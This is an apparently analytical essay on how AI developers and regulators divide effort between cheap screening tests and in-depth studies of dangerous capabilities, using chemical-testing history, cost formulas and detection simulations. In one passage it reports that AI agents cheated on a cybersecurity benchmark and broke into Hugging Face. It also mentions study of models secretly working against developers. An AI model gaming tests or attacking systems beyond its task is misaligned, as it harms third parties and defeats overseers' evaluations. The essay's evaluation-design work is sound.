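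Safeguards burden users too. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. This is a serious drawback in cybersecurity, because repairing flaws requires many of the same abilities as exploiting them. OpenAI's response is to give trusted defenders access first and then widen it. The company also has a commercial reason to do so because, according to Fortune (2026), it regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

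### When almost every model is flagged

When a screen flags every model, its positive predictive value equals the prevalence, so a flag gives the developer no new information and can't help it choose between models. This has nearly happened in biology. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for the same reason as ChatGPT agent, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) shows that it was still doing so in March 2026. By then, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests the company could run.

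The safeguards may still be justified. If most new models could plausibly be dangerous and filters are cheap, a developer can protect all of them and use its testers to look for the next threshold. Much of the work also carries over to later models. For example, OpenAI based its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.4 Thinking on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also did not flag every ability, because it judged that GPT-5.4 Thinking had no plausible chance of reaching High in AI self-improvement.

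A temporary precaution can easily become permanent. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might relax its safeguards if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, but in February 2026 it was still working to improve them. Keeping them may well have been right, given how quickly models were advancing. But a developer that already has safeguards in place has less reason to pay for a study that might show they are unnecessary.

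### When others need convincing

A company can restrict its own model because it is worried, but it needs better evidence to persuade competitors or governments to adopt similar restrictions. Anthropic faced this problem when even a laboratory trial it supported did not settle how dangerous its models were, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity". It concluded that this uncertainty left it with a "weak external case" for industry-wide action.

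Precautionary labels can add to the confusion. OpenAI said in its system card only that GPT-5.3-Codex might have reached High, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader could not tell how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was only treating as if it had. Developers could avoid much of this confusion by always stating whether a label is a finding or a precaution.

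Acting early does not stop a developer from gathering stronger evidence afterwards. OpenAI restricted Astra on preliminary results, and 25 days later it could cite working attacks on well-protected software. Governments could also place the burden of proof on developers by law, as they do with medicines, which companies must show to be safe and effective before selling them. A regulator would then not have to prove that each model was dangerous. But legislators would first need enough evidence to justify such a law, and a company's decision to restrict its own models is unlikely to persuade them on its own.

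## The case for in-depth study whatever the screen says

The first two views, confirming a flag and acting on it at once, both depend on the screen raising a flag. If the screen clears a dangerous model, the developer does not look further and adds no safeguards. Under the third view, experts should study the cases with the gravest possible consequences even when their scores are low, because a screen can find only the hazards its designers thought to test for.

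### What a low score leaves open

OpenAI itself describes a measured ability as a lower bound. A model that solves 45% of a set of tasks might solve more with better prompts or tools. Suppose it becomes dangerous at 60%. The model is then safe only if better prompts or tools would add less than 15 points, and the score doesn't show how much they would add.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses several elicitation methods to narrow this gap, but its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match what a well-motivated attacker would get out of a model.

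Supporters of screening can respond by adding a safety margin, such as flagging models at 40% instead of 60%. This works if screening underestimates every model by about the same amount. If it underestimates one model by 5 points and another by 30, a margin wide enough for the second would flag almost every model. However, an in-depth study also gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, though usually a higher one than screening gives. If experts spend three weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model and fail, someone else might still succeed.

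A margin is little use against a hazard that the test does not measure. Suppose 10 of the 50 hazardous chemicals in the invented example cause a kind of harm the screen was not designed to detect, as has happened with real chemicals that passed their tests. If the screen catches 80% of the other 40, it finds 32, and its overall sensitivity is 64%. Lowering the cutoff would catch those 10 only by accident. AISI found a similar problem within cybersecurity, where a model's performance varied so much between areas that a low score in one did little to predict its performance in the others.

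The Hugging Face breach is a clear example from AI. OpenAI's agents broke into the company while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A benchmark score only shows how many tasks the agents completed, so someone has to look at what they did to learn that they would attack a real company to complete them.

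### Identifying the threat before choosing the test

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a different argument in 2024 about biological design tools, which are specialised AI programs for work such as designing proteins. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues point out that a test of whether a tool can design new toxins is useless for a tool that assembles genomes. The tools also help with different stages of making a weapon, and it was unclear which stage was the greatest obstacle for attackers. An evaluator who starts by choosing a test therefore has to guess which threat to test for.

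Smith and colleagues would begin by reviewing the scientific literature and interviewing experts about many types of tool. If this identifies a high-risk type but doesn't give enough information for a decision, a red team could try to get harmful results from tools of that type. Evaluators could then turn the red team's findings into automated tests for later models. This reverses the usual order, in which automated tests come first.

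Smith and colleagues do not propose studying everything in depth, however. Their expert review is in effect a first tier, with people doing the screening. They say one advantage is that reviewing literature and consulting experts takes fewer resources than building evaluations, so assessors can cover more tools. They also warn that an evaluation can itself create a danger, because its designers may have to supply information about how to carry out a step in making a weapon.

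AISI also starts from the threat when it tests general-purpose models. Its staff map how an ability could lead to harm, then design tests for the steps along the way. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, for example, they might take prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users. Yet AISI still tests in tiers, moving from automated tests to more intensive study only when the results are worrying or surprising. AISI calls it an open question how far the lower tiers can replace the higher ones, since the lower tiers may produce false negatives.

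A developer can therefore accept that experts should identify the threats and still screen for them afterwards. The disagreement is about hazards the experts did not foresee and whether there are few enough models to look for those hazards directly.

### How many studies it would take

Chemical regulators face tens of thousands of substances, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so studying all of their models closely may be feasible.

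Any count of frontier models is rough, because the frontier has no fixed boundary. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluation reports from 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models. The reports cover at least 12 models, some released in late 2024. None of the 12 came from Google or xAI, so 20 is a reasonable working figure for a year.

A recent in-depth study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), or about 27.5 weeks of one person's work. The table uses that figure for the work each study takes and assumes that each person works 46 weeks a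 year. The numbers of checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), variants and harnesses are also assumptions.

| What gets an in-depth study | Studies a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models, once each | 20 | 12 |
| Each model in 3 risk domains | 60 | 36 |
| The same at 3 checkpoints | 180 | 108 |
| The same for 3 fine-tuned variants | 540 | 323 |
| The same with 4 harnesses | 2,160 | 1,291 |

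Sixty studies a year looks feasible for the industry. Even 180 might be, if companies paid to train more evaluators. The last two rows would require hundreds of specialists. METR published only two model evaluation reports in 2026 up to late November, although it was also doing company-wide assessments. More thorough studies would use up the supply of evaluators sooner. If each took six people four months, 60 studies would need about 135 staff instead of 36.

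Limited time with models and limited access to them may be bigger obstacles than money. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. But outside testers say in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they sometimes get days with a model where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection to it, with a usage cap.

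Laboratory trials become impractical much earlier. The virus trial used 153 novices, and repeating it for 20 models a year would require more than 3,000 new participants, because people who have practised the techniques are no longer novices.

So the argument from small numbers works for models but not for every version of them. A developer could study only the most capable combination of checkpoint, variant and harness, and assume that the others are no more dangerous. But it would have to screen all of them with a cheap test to find that combination.

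The argument is weaker still for biological design tools. Many university groups and companies build them, and some of the best need little computing power, so regulators cannot find the important ones by looking for large training runs. Their caseload looks more like that of chemical regulators.

### Studying flagships and checking cleared models at random

A developer could give every new flagship an in-depth study and screen the rest. If five developers each released two flagships a year, studying each one in three risk domains would take 30 studies a year. In its first year, AISI focused on models likely to match or surpass the best available, using training compute as a guide. It acknowledged that this approach could miss other dangerous systems.

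Random checks would cover some of these. The developer, or preferably an outsider, would randomly pick a few of the models the screen had cleared and study them as thoroughly as if it had flagged them. This would provide evidence about the screen's false negatives and give developers less reason to choose an easy screen, since any model that passed might still face a full study.

With so few models, however, the results would be hard to interpret. Suppose a screen clears 15 of the year's 20 models and evaluators study five of those 15. If one of the 15 is dangerous, the evaluators have a one in three chance of finding it. Even if five are dangerous, they have an 8% chance of finding none. Evaluators could combine results from several companies and years, but only if the models and tests were similar enough to compare.

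For chemicals, the difficulty is cost. The regulator in the invented example cleared 865 chemicals, 10 of which were hazardous. If it studied 100 of the 865 at random, it could expect to find about one of the hazardous ones. Random checks are therefore better for estimating how much a screen misses than for finding the specific cases.

Evaluators could also run in-depth assessments on a fixed schedule, without waiting for a worrying score. METR (2025) planned regular assessments of whether AI companies' systems posed a serious near-term risk of escaping human control. With a fixed schedule, however, a company knows when the next assessment is coming.

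### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. They can investigate something odd without waiting for a screening test to flag it. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators access like an employee's.

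Anthropic first named Accenture, which it pays directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business ties to the developer.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff got company computers, office space and internal tools, and may publish without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require them to remove certain information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access, with only METR at the top. SecureBio, the biosecurity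 organisation, is at the lowest level, where evaluators carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. This fits oddly with the third view, since biological weapons are among the most serious hazards developers test for.

METR's research on AI progress at Anthropic, published on 5 November, began before these arrangements and was separate from them, but it gives an idea of what close access can reveal. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

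Outsiders cannot easily check these findings because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

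OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, as the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
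- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These are substantial studies that no flag had to trigger, but they come with less access than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or commercial grounds and choose which staff Apollo speaks to. Thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The first assessments also focus on how models behave during training and internal use, so they do not show whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

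### Blind spots and repeatability

People who favour screening reply that experts miss things too. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic, after it and OpenAI tested each other's models, also said that "no single research team" could explore every useful idea for an evaluation. Outsiders help, but they have specialities and limited time too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people at a company as large as Anthropic will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents.

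The investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports his point. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones reported that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. In-depth study can therefore end up depending on the kind of automated judgement it was meant to improve on.

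Open-ended studies are also hard to repeat. AISI says that red teams usually test each scenario only once, so a difference between two models may reflect luck or a different expert. A fixed question set has its own faults, but developers can run it on every new model and see what has changed. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that broadening an evaluation from one model to a whole system, or to several agents, adds sources of variation to the result. That makes it harder to compare this year's in-depth study with last year's.

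Some structure would help in-depth study. Apollo has named in advance four claims that it will assess at OpenAI, including that models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal use, and it will report any questions it could not answer. Another evaluator could examine the same claims in a later model. Experts can also turn what they discover into a repeatable test, as Smith and colleagues suggest, so that the screen for every later model covers hazards that red teams have already found.

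## How sensitive the screen must be and how to divide the budget

A developer that studies only flagged models will miss some dangerous ones that it would have caught by studying every model. It can miss fewer by flagging more models, building a better screen or making the in-depth study more thorough. All three cost money, and some prevent far more misses than others for the same spending.

### Two tests in a row

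If testers act only on cases that both the screen and the in-depth study flag, the pair cannot catch more hazards than either test would alone. Every hazard the pair catches is one that the screen flagged and that the study then confirmed. In general:

overall sensitivity = screen's sensitivity × share of flagged hazardous cases that the study confirms

Suppose the screen has a sensitivity of 80% and the study 90%. If their errors are independent, the study catches 90% of the hazardous cases that the screen flags, so the overall sensitivity is 80% × 90%, or 72%.

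However, the screen's errors and the study's errors are often related. Suppose the screen flags eight of ten hazardous cases, and the study would detect nine if it examined all ten. Together they catch eight if the case the study would miss is one the screen cleared, and seven if it is one the screen flagged. If the errors are independent, they catch 7.2 on average.

Shared blind spots therefore raise overall sensitivity above the product of the two tests' sensitivities, though never above the sensitivity of the weaker test. The increase occurs only because the screen has already missed some of the hazards that the study would miss. Shared blind spots also make the study look more sensitive than it is. A developer whose experts confirm every dangerous model that reaches them may conclude that they rarely miss anything, when the models they would miss never reach them.

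When the screen and the in-depth study share errors, the study corrects fewer of the screen's false alarms. Suppose the screen flags 19 of 190 harmless cases. A study with a specificity of 95% would wrongly flag about 10 of the 190 if it were run on all of them. If its errors are independent of the screen's, it wrongly confirms about one of the 19. If both tests rest on the same mistaken idea of what makes a model dangerous, it could wrongly confirm nine or ten, far more than a developer who assumed independent errors would expect.

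Longer sequences of tests miss more hazards. Three tests in a row, each with 90% sensitivity and independent errors, catch 73% of hazards. Informal sorting also counts as a test. If a developer exempts some models before screening, and 95% of the dangerous ones still go on to be screened, the 72% in the example falls to 68%.

A developer can also set a target and calculate how sensitive the screen must be to meet it. If the in-depth study catches 90% of the hazards it examines and the two stages' errors are independent, catching 85% of hazards overall requires a screen with a sensitivity of at least 94%. Catching 90% overall would require a screen that missed nothing, which in practice means studying every case.

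### The cost of catching one more case

In this invented example, a regulator has 200 cases, of which 10 are hazardous. The screen costs $20,000 per case, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The in-depth study costs $1 million per case, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The example assumes that errors are independent. The results are averages, so they include fractions of a case.

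The screen flags eight of the hazardous cases and 19 of the harmless ones, so the regulator pays $27 million for 27 studies, plus $4 million for screening. The regulator could instead lower the screen's cut-off, which raises its sensitivity to 95% and cuts its specificity to 70%, or skip the screen and study all 200 cases.

| Plan | Studies | Hazards caught | False alarms after study | Total cost | Cost of each extra hazard caught |
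|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict screen, then study | 27 | 7.2 | 0.95 | $31 million | $4.3 million |
| Looser screen, then study | 66.5 | 8.55 | 2.85 | $70.5 million | $29 million |
| Study everything | 200 | 9 | 9.5 | $200 million | $288 million |

The last column compares each plan with the one above it, and the strict screen with doing nothing. Loosening the screen costs another $39.5 million and catches 1.35 more hazards, or about $29 million per extra hazard. Studying everything costs a further $129.5 million and catches less than half a hazard more, or $288 million per extra hazard. Whether that is too much depends on the harm, because it would be an absurd price for catching a chemical that causes mild rashes but a low one for catching a model that could help start a pandemic.

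Under the strict screen, most of the money goes to studying harmless cases. Of the 27 studies, 19 are of cases that turn out to be safe, and screening accounts for only 13% of the total cost. Raising the screen's specificity from 90% to 95% would save $9.5 million without missing any more hazards.

Loosening the cut-off is also an expensive way to gain sensitivity if a better screen is available. Suppose the regulator could raise sensitivity to 95% and keep specificity at 90%, for example by putting more effort into each test. It would then need only 28.5 studies to catch the same 8.55 hazards. The better screen would be cheaper overall than the looser one as long as it cost less than $210,000 per case, more than ten times the original price. Similarly, AI developers could spend much more on elicitation before it became cheaper to send more models to the experts.

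Spending more on the in-depth study helps less. Even a perfect study would raise the number of hazards the strict plan catches only from 7.2 to 8, because it cannot catch the two that the screen cleared.

### When a case is worth studying

The escalation rule needs a cut-off, and the regulator can derive one from the same quantities. A study of a hazardous case finds the hazard with a probability equal to the study's sensitivity, and finding it averts a loss. Ignoring false alarms, a study is worth its cost when

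probability of hazard > cost of study / (study's sensitivity × loss averted)

Suppose catching a hazard averts $100 million of harm, net of the cost of the restrictions that prevent it. For a $1 million study with a sensitivity of 90%, the cut-off is 1 / (0.9 × 100), or about 1.1%. Under the strict screen, a flagged case has a 30% chance of being hazardous and a cleared one about 1.2%. On these figures the regulator should study every case, although the cleared cases are only slightly above the cut-off.

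False alarms change the answer. When a study wrongly condemns a harmless case, the regulator imposes restrictions for nothing. The expected gain from a study is the probability of hazard times the study's sensitivity times the loss averted. From this the regulator subtracts the probability that the case is harmless, times the study's false-alarm rate (1 minus its specificity), times the cost of a false alarm. What is left must exceed the price of the study. Rearranged, the condition is

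probability of hazard > (cost of study + A) / (study's sensitivity × loss averted + A)

where A is the false-alarm rate times the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $20 million, A is 5% of that, or $1 million. The cut-off becomes 2 / 91, or 2.2%, twice what it was. Cleared cases now fall below it, and the regulator should study only the flagged ones.

Once the loss averted exceeds about $190 million, it is again worth studying the cleared cases despite the false alarms. So even with a good screen, it makes sense to study some models whatever the screen shows if the harm would be very large and the screen leaves some chance of it.

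These formulas assume that the regulator would do nothing about a case it had not studied. But a case with a 30% chance of hazard is worth restricting at once, because the expected benefit is $30 million (30% of $100 million) and the expected cost is $14 million (70% of $20 million). The study is then useful for showing which restrictions the regulator can lift. Lifting them from harmless cases saves $13.4 million on average. The study will also wrongly clear some hazardous cases, at an expected cost of $3 million. Subtracting this and the study's $1 million price leaves a net value of about $9.4 million.

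On these numbers, a study also stops being worthwhile once the probability of hazard passes 62%, because the expected losses from wrongly clearing a case, plus the price of the study, outweigh the savings from lifting restrictions. The best policy is therefore to clear cases below 2.2%, study those between 2.2% and 62%, and restrict the rest without further study, leaving the money for other uses. If cases stay unrestricted while they are being studied, harm done during that time would narrow the range worth studying.

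Such formulas need a price for each kind of harm, and for many AI risks any price would be a guess. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule for chemical testing that needs no such price. A decision-maker sets a target level of risk and calculates a range for the true risk. They act if the whole range lies above the target, do not act if it lies below, and gather more data only if the range includes the target.

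A tiered programme can start without settling any of this. In December 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked manufacturers to sponsor tiered testing of 23 chemicals that children might be exposed to. Yokota, Gray and colleagues (2004), in *Tiered Chemical Testing*, pointed out that the programme needed clear criteria for when existing information on a chemical was enough.

### Measuring what the screen misses

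All of this arithmetic depends on knowing the screen's sensitivity, which a developer cannot estimate if it studies only flagged cases. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors often order the confirming test only for patients whose first test was positive.

This example assumes for simplicity that the in-depth study is always right. The regulator has records of 200 cases, 27 flags and eight confirmed hazards. These records would be the same whether there were 10 hazardous cases, which gives a sensitivity of 80%, or 20, which gives 40%. The two or 12 missed hazards would be among the 173 cases that the screen cleared and nobody studied. If the regulator calculates sensitivity from the studied cases alone, it gets 100%, because only flagged cases were studied.

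A random sample of cleared cases solves the problem, provided there are enough of them. Suppose the regulator pools ten such groups. Out of 2,000 cases the screen has flagged 270, of which 80 were hazardous, and cleared 1,730. The regulator picks 173 of the cleared cases at random, studies them and finds two hazards. Each sampled case stands for ten, so it estimates that the screen missed 20 hazards:

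estimated sensitivity = 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

The sample contains only two hazards, so the 95% confidence interval for the screen's sensitivity is wide, from about 53% to 97%. The sample costs $173 million, on top of the $270 million for studying the flagged cases.

The regulator can get more from the same money by sampling unevenly. Cases that scored just below the cut-off are probably the most likely to be hazards the screen missed. The regulator could study half of those cases and 5% of the rest, then count each hazard found in the first group as two and each found in the second as 20. These weights correct for the uneven sampling, so the estimate stays unbiased.

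If the in-depth study misses 10% of the hazards among both flagged and cleared cases, the estimate of the screen's sensitivity is still 80%, because both counts shrink by the same proportion. But if the study and the screen share blind spots, the study misses a larger share of the hazards among cleared cases, and the screen appears more sensitive than it is. Random sampling can't reveal hazards that neither test can detect.

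### How well short-term tests predicted cancer in rodents

Toxicologists have measured the sensitivity of a real screen, and their early estimates were much too high. Researchers first ran the Ames test on known animal carcinogens to validate it, and only later used it to screen chemicals whose effects they did not know, according to the National Academies' *The Mutagenicity of Carcinogenic Compounds*. In *An evaluation of 6 short-term tests for detecting organic chemical carcinogens*, Purchase, Longstaff and colleagues (1978) tried six cheap tests on 120 chemicals, of which 58 were carcinogens and 62 were not, according to published experiments. The bacterial mutation test classified 93% of them correctly and a test for cancerous changes in cultured cells classified 94% correctly. The two together did better than either alone.

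Nine years later, *Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (Tennant et al., 1987) found that four short-term tests each agreed with rodent studies for about 60% of 73 chemicals, with no significant difference between the tests. The chemicals had recently been through two-year studies at the US National Cancer Institute and the National Toxicology Program. The four tests were the Ames test in *Salmonella* bacteria, a mutation test in mouse lymphoma cells, and two tests for chromosome changes in hamster ovary cells.

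Every chemical had a rodent study regardless of its short-term test results, so the design avoided verification bias and could reveal carcinogens that the short-term tests missed. *Comparative evaluation of genetic toxicity patterns of carcinogens and noncarcinogens*, a companion paper on the same 73 chemicals, reports that the Ames test was positive for only about half of the carcinogens and for 4 of the 29 noncarcinogens, which gives a sensitivity of about 50% and a specificity of 86%.

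One likely reason for the drop is the choice of chemicals. Early validation sets covered the best-known families of carcinogens, many of which cause the DNA damage that the Ames test detects. The newer rodent studies included more chemicals that cause tumours in other ways. A screen's measured sensitivity therefore depends on which hazards the testers try it on, and a set of familiar hazards will make the screen look more sensitive than it is. An AI developer that checks its screen only against kinds of misuse it already understands may overestimate the screen's sensitivity in the same way.

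Tennant and colleagues also looked at whether several cheap tests could catch hazards that any one of them missed. Two screens that each catch half of all hazards would together catch 75% if their errors were independent. But the four tests mostly gave the same results, and no combination improved substantially on the Ames test alone. When a chemical passed the Ames test, the other three did not reliably show whether it was a carcinogen. In 2010, *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay*, a review of the test's history, still found no reliable way to assess such chemicals. By analogy, a second set of biology questions may add little to the first if it measures the same kind of knowledge.

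Positive results were more useful. About 22 of the 26 chemicals that the Ames test flagged were carcinogens, a positive predictive value of 85%. But that figure depends heavily on the sample, in which 60% of the 73 chemicals were carcinogens. If only 5% had been, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 16%. Cooper, Saracci and Cole (1979), in *Describing the validity of carcinogen screening tests*, had already warned toxicologists that predictive value is a poor measure of a screen's usefulness, although many used it as one.

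### Whether an inaccurate screen is worth running

The year before the 73-chemical comparison, Omenn and Lave (1986) argued in *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity* that the newest laboratory tests were accurate enough to deal with the backlog of untested chemicals. They weighed the social costs of false negatives, which leave people exposed to carcinogens, against those of false positives, which deprive people of useful chemicals. Nobody knew the true ratio between these costs, so they tried a range of ratios.

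The lower accuracy found in 1987 weakens their conclusion but doesn't overturn it. The invented regulator has 1,000 chemicals, 50 of them hazardous. If it restricts every chemical the Ames test flags, then with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 86%, it catches 25 hazardous chemicals and wrongly restricts about 131 harmless ones. Ignoring the small cost of the test itself, screening beats doing nothing if a missed hazard costs more than about five times as much as a false alarm. If it costs ten times as much, as it might for a widely used carcinogen, the screen is worth running. Sending the flagged chemicals for further study would lower the break-even point if the studies cost much less than the restrictions they lifted.

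Expensive tests can also fail the same check. Hagiwara and colleagues describe a 1988 analysis in which Lave and others compared two-year rodent studies with no testing. Lave and others used a simple table that classified chemicals by whether they cause cancer in people and whether they cause it in rodents, and concluded that for most chemicals the studies were not worth their cost. The cut-off formula also shows that a study's expected benefit can be smaller than its cost when the chemical is unlikely to be hazardous and the study is expensive and sometimes wrong.

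Researchers call this kind of calculation value-of-information analysis. Toxicologists have published such analyses since the 1980s, but the EPA (2023) said in a presentation that the field lacked practical applications to real problems. That is a reason to treat the formulas as a guide to which quantities matter, not as a proven regulatory procedure. Hagiwara and colleagues added the cost of waiting for a result to the earlier models. In their simplified examples, a faster test could be more valuable even if it reduced uncertainty less, and cheaper tests also let the same budget cover more chemicals.

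### Testing several cases at once

Testers can also save money by making one test cover several cases. In 1943 the economist Robert Dorfman proposed a way to screen US army recruits for syphilis with fewer blood tests. A laboratory would mix blood from several recruits and test the mixture. A negative result would clear the whole group, and the laboratory would test each recruit separately only if the result was positive.

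For groups of k people, each with an independent probability p of being infected, the expected number of tests per person is

1/k + 1 − (1 − p)^k

The 1/k is each person's share of the group test. The rest is the probability that at least one member is infected, in which case everyone in the group needs an individual test. If 1% of recruits are infected, the best group size is 11 and the laboratory needs about 0.2 tests per person, 80% fewer than if it tested everyone individually. At 5%, the best size is five and the saving falls to 57%. Above about 31%, no group size saves tests, because too many groups test positive.

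AI developers do something similar when they study the strongest member of a family of models and apply the result to the rest. If no weaker model can do anything dangerous that the strongest cannot, clearing the strongest clears them all. This method has two advantages over mixing blood. The first study assesses one of the models individually, so a worrying result leaves one fewer to check. Related models also tend to be all dangerous or all harmless, which makes group testing more efficient. Suppose a family has four models, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the chances were independent, 19% of such families would contain at least one dangerous model. If the four were always all dangerous or all harmless, only 5% would, and the developer would need an average of 1.15 studies per family instead of four.

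A clear ordering of the models helps even when the strongest one turns out to be dangerous. The developer can next study a model from the middle of the family and keep halving the range. With 16 models, the developer would find where the danger starts in at most five studies.

A mixed sample contains blood from every recruit, but a study of the strongest model tests only that model, so the comparison fails if the models are ranked wrongly. A smaller model fine-tuned on virology may be better at virology than the flagship, or may refuse less often. The developer should therefore pick the strongest model separately for each risk, and screen the others to check that the ranking holds. Mixing blood can also fail, since a large group can dilute an infected sample until the test misses it.

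### A simulation of tests that fall behind

Unlike chemicals, AI models may become more dangerous while regulators are building tests for them. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when testing does not keep up.

Their model places danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in the examples. Each test targets a level on the scale, and the evaluators' estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which a test has detected it. The estimate is a lower bound. How far it falls short depends on a detection rate, which can differ from one part of the scale to another. If the rate is constant, the chance that evaluators have not yet noticed a model crossing a threshold is

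e^(−detection rate × distance past the threshold)

With a threshold at 5, a detection rate of 0.5 and a model that has reached 10, this is e^(−2.5), or about 8%.

Bova and colleagues compared weak testing with testing that had four times the detection rate. When the detection rate was constant across the whole scale, even weak testing did fairly well. It missed the crossing a little under 10% of the time and otherwise detected it after an average of 1.5 further steps of progress, compared with 0.5 steps for the stronger tests.

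They then let the detection rate drop to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The weak programme missed the crossing 40% of the time and the strong one about 10%. The strong programme did better mainly because it had a good chance of noticing the crossing between levels 5 and 6, before the detection rate dropped. When they moved the threshold above level 6, both programmes missed it more than 80% of the time.

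In the simulations, evaluators can fail in two ways. They can systematically underestimate how dangerous models are. With a constant detection rate, the gap between estimated and actual danger settles at 1 divided by the rate, so a rate of 0.5 leaves a gap of two points on the scale. Where testing becomes sparser, the gap grows with every new model. Evaluators can also be late to detect that a model has crossed the threshold, especially if they have concentrated their tests below it and built few above it.

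When Bova and colleagues put nearly all the testing above level 6, evaluators had a good chance of eventually noticing the threshold crossing, but about one step later than with even coverage. Until then, evaluators badly underestimated how dangerous models were becoming, so they had little warning that the threshold was close. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the estimated ability of current models and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn against starting late, because evaluators then have to build more tests in less time, with less evidence about how fast the danger is growing.

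Competition could produce the same pattern. In another simulation, developers pay for good tests at first, then cut back as the pressure to release models grows. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, and the bias even shrinks, but it jumps just after the threshold, once models outgrow those tests. A developer in this position could point to a good record just as its tests stopped working.

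The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and found it too hard to work out the detection rates of real tests. Their model leaves out false alarms and treats danger as a single quantity, although a model may be strong in one dangerous field and weak in another. It also assumes that the results of new tests at a given level are independent of the results of old ones, so more tests always mean better detection. The results for the 73 chemicals give reason to doubt that assumption, since three extra tests added almost nothing to the Ames test.

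## When testing can stop and what a clean result shows

Testers can also save money within a single test. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests usually consists of hundreds or thousands of trials, and the result may be clear long before the last one. If the model gives harmful answers to half of the first 40 requests, the next 460 are unlikely to change the conclusion. In sequential testing, the tester looks at results as they arrive and stops once there is enough evidence for a decision. When the harm is very rare, though, even thousands of trials without a failure may not be enough to decide.

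### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the best-known stopping rule in 1945. To use it, the tester first picks two failure rates to tell apart, such as an acceptable 1% and an unacceptable 5%. The tester also picks a false-alarm rate α for acceptable models (1 minus the specificity) and a miss rate β for unacceptable ones (1 minus the sensitivity).

After each trial, the tester works out how much more probable the result is at a 5% failure rate than at 1%, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. A failure is five times as probable at 5%, so it adds ln(5), or 1.61. A pass is slightly less probable, 95% against 99%, so it adds ln(0.95/0.99), or about −0.041. Testing stops when the total reaches one of two boundaries:

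flag the model if the total reaches ln[(1 − β)/α]

clear the model if the total reaches ln[β/(1 − α)]

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are ln(19) and ln(1/19), or +2.94 and −2.94. A model that passes 72 trials in a row is cleared, and one that fails twice early on is flagged. Each failure cancels out about 39 passes.

| Failures so far | Flag if the latest failure came by trial | Otherwise clear at trial |
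|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |

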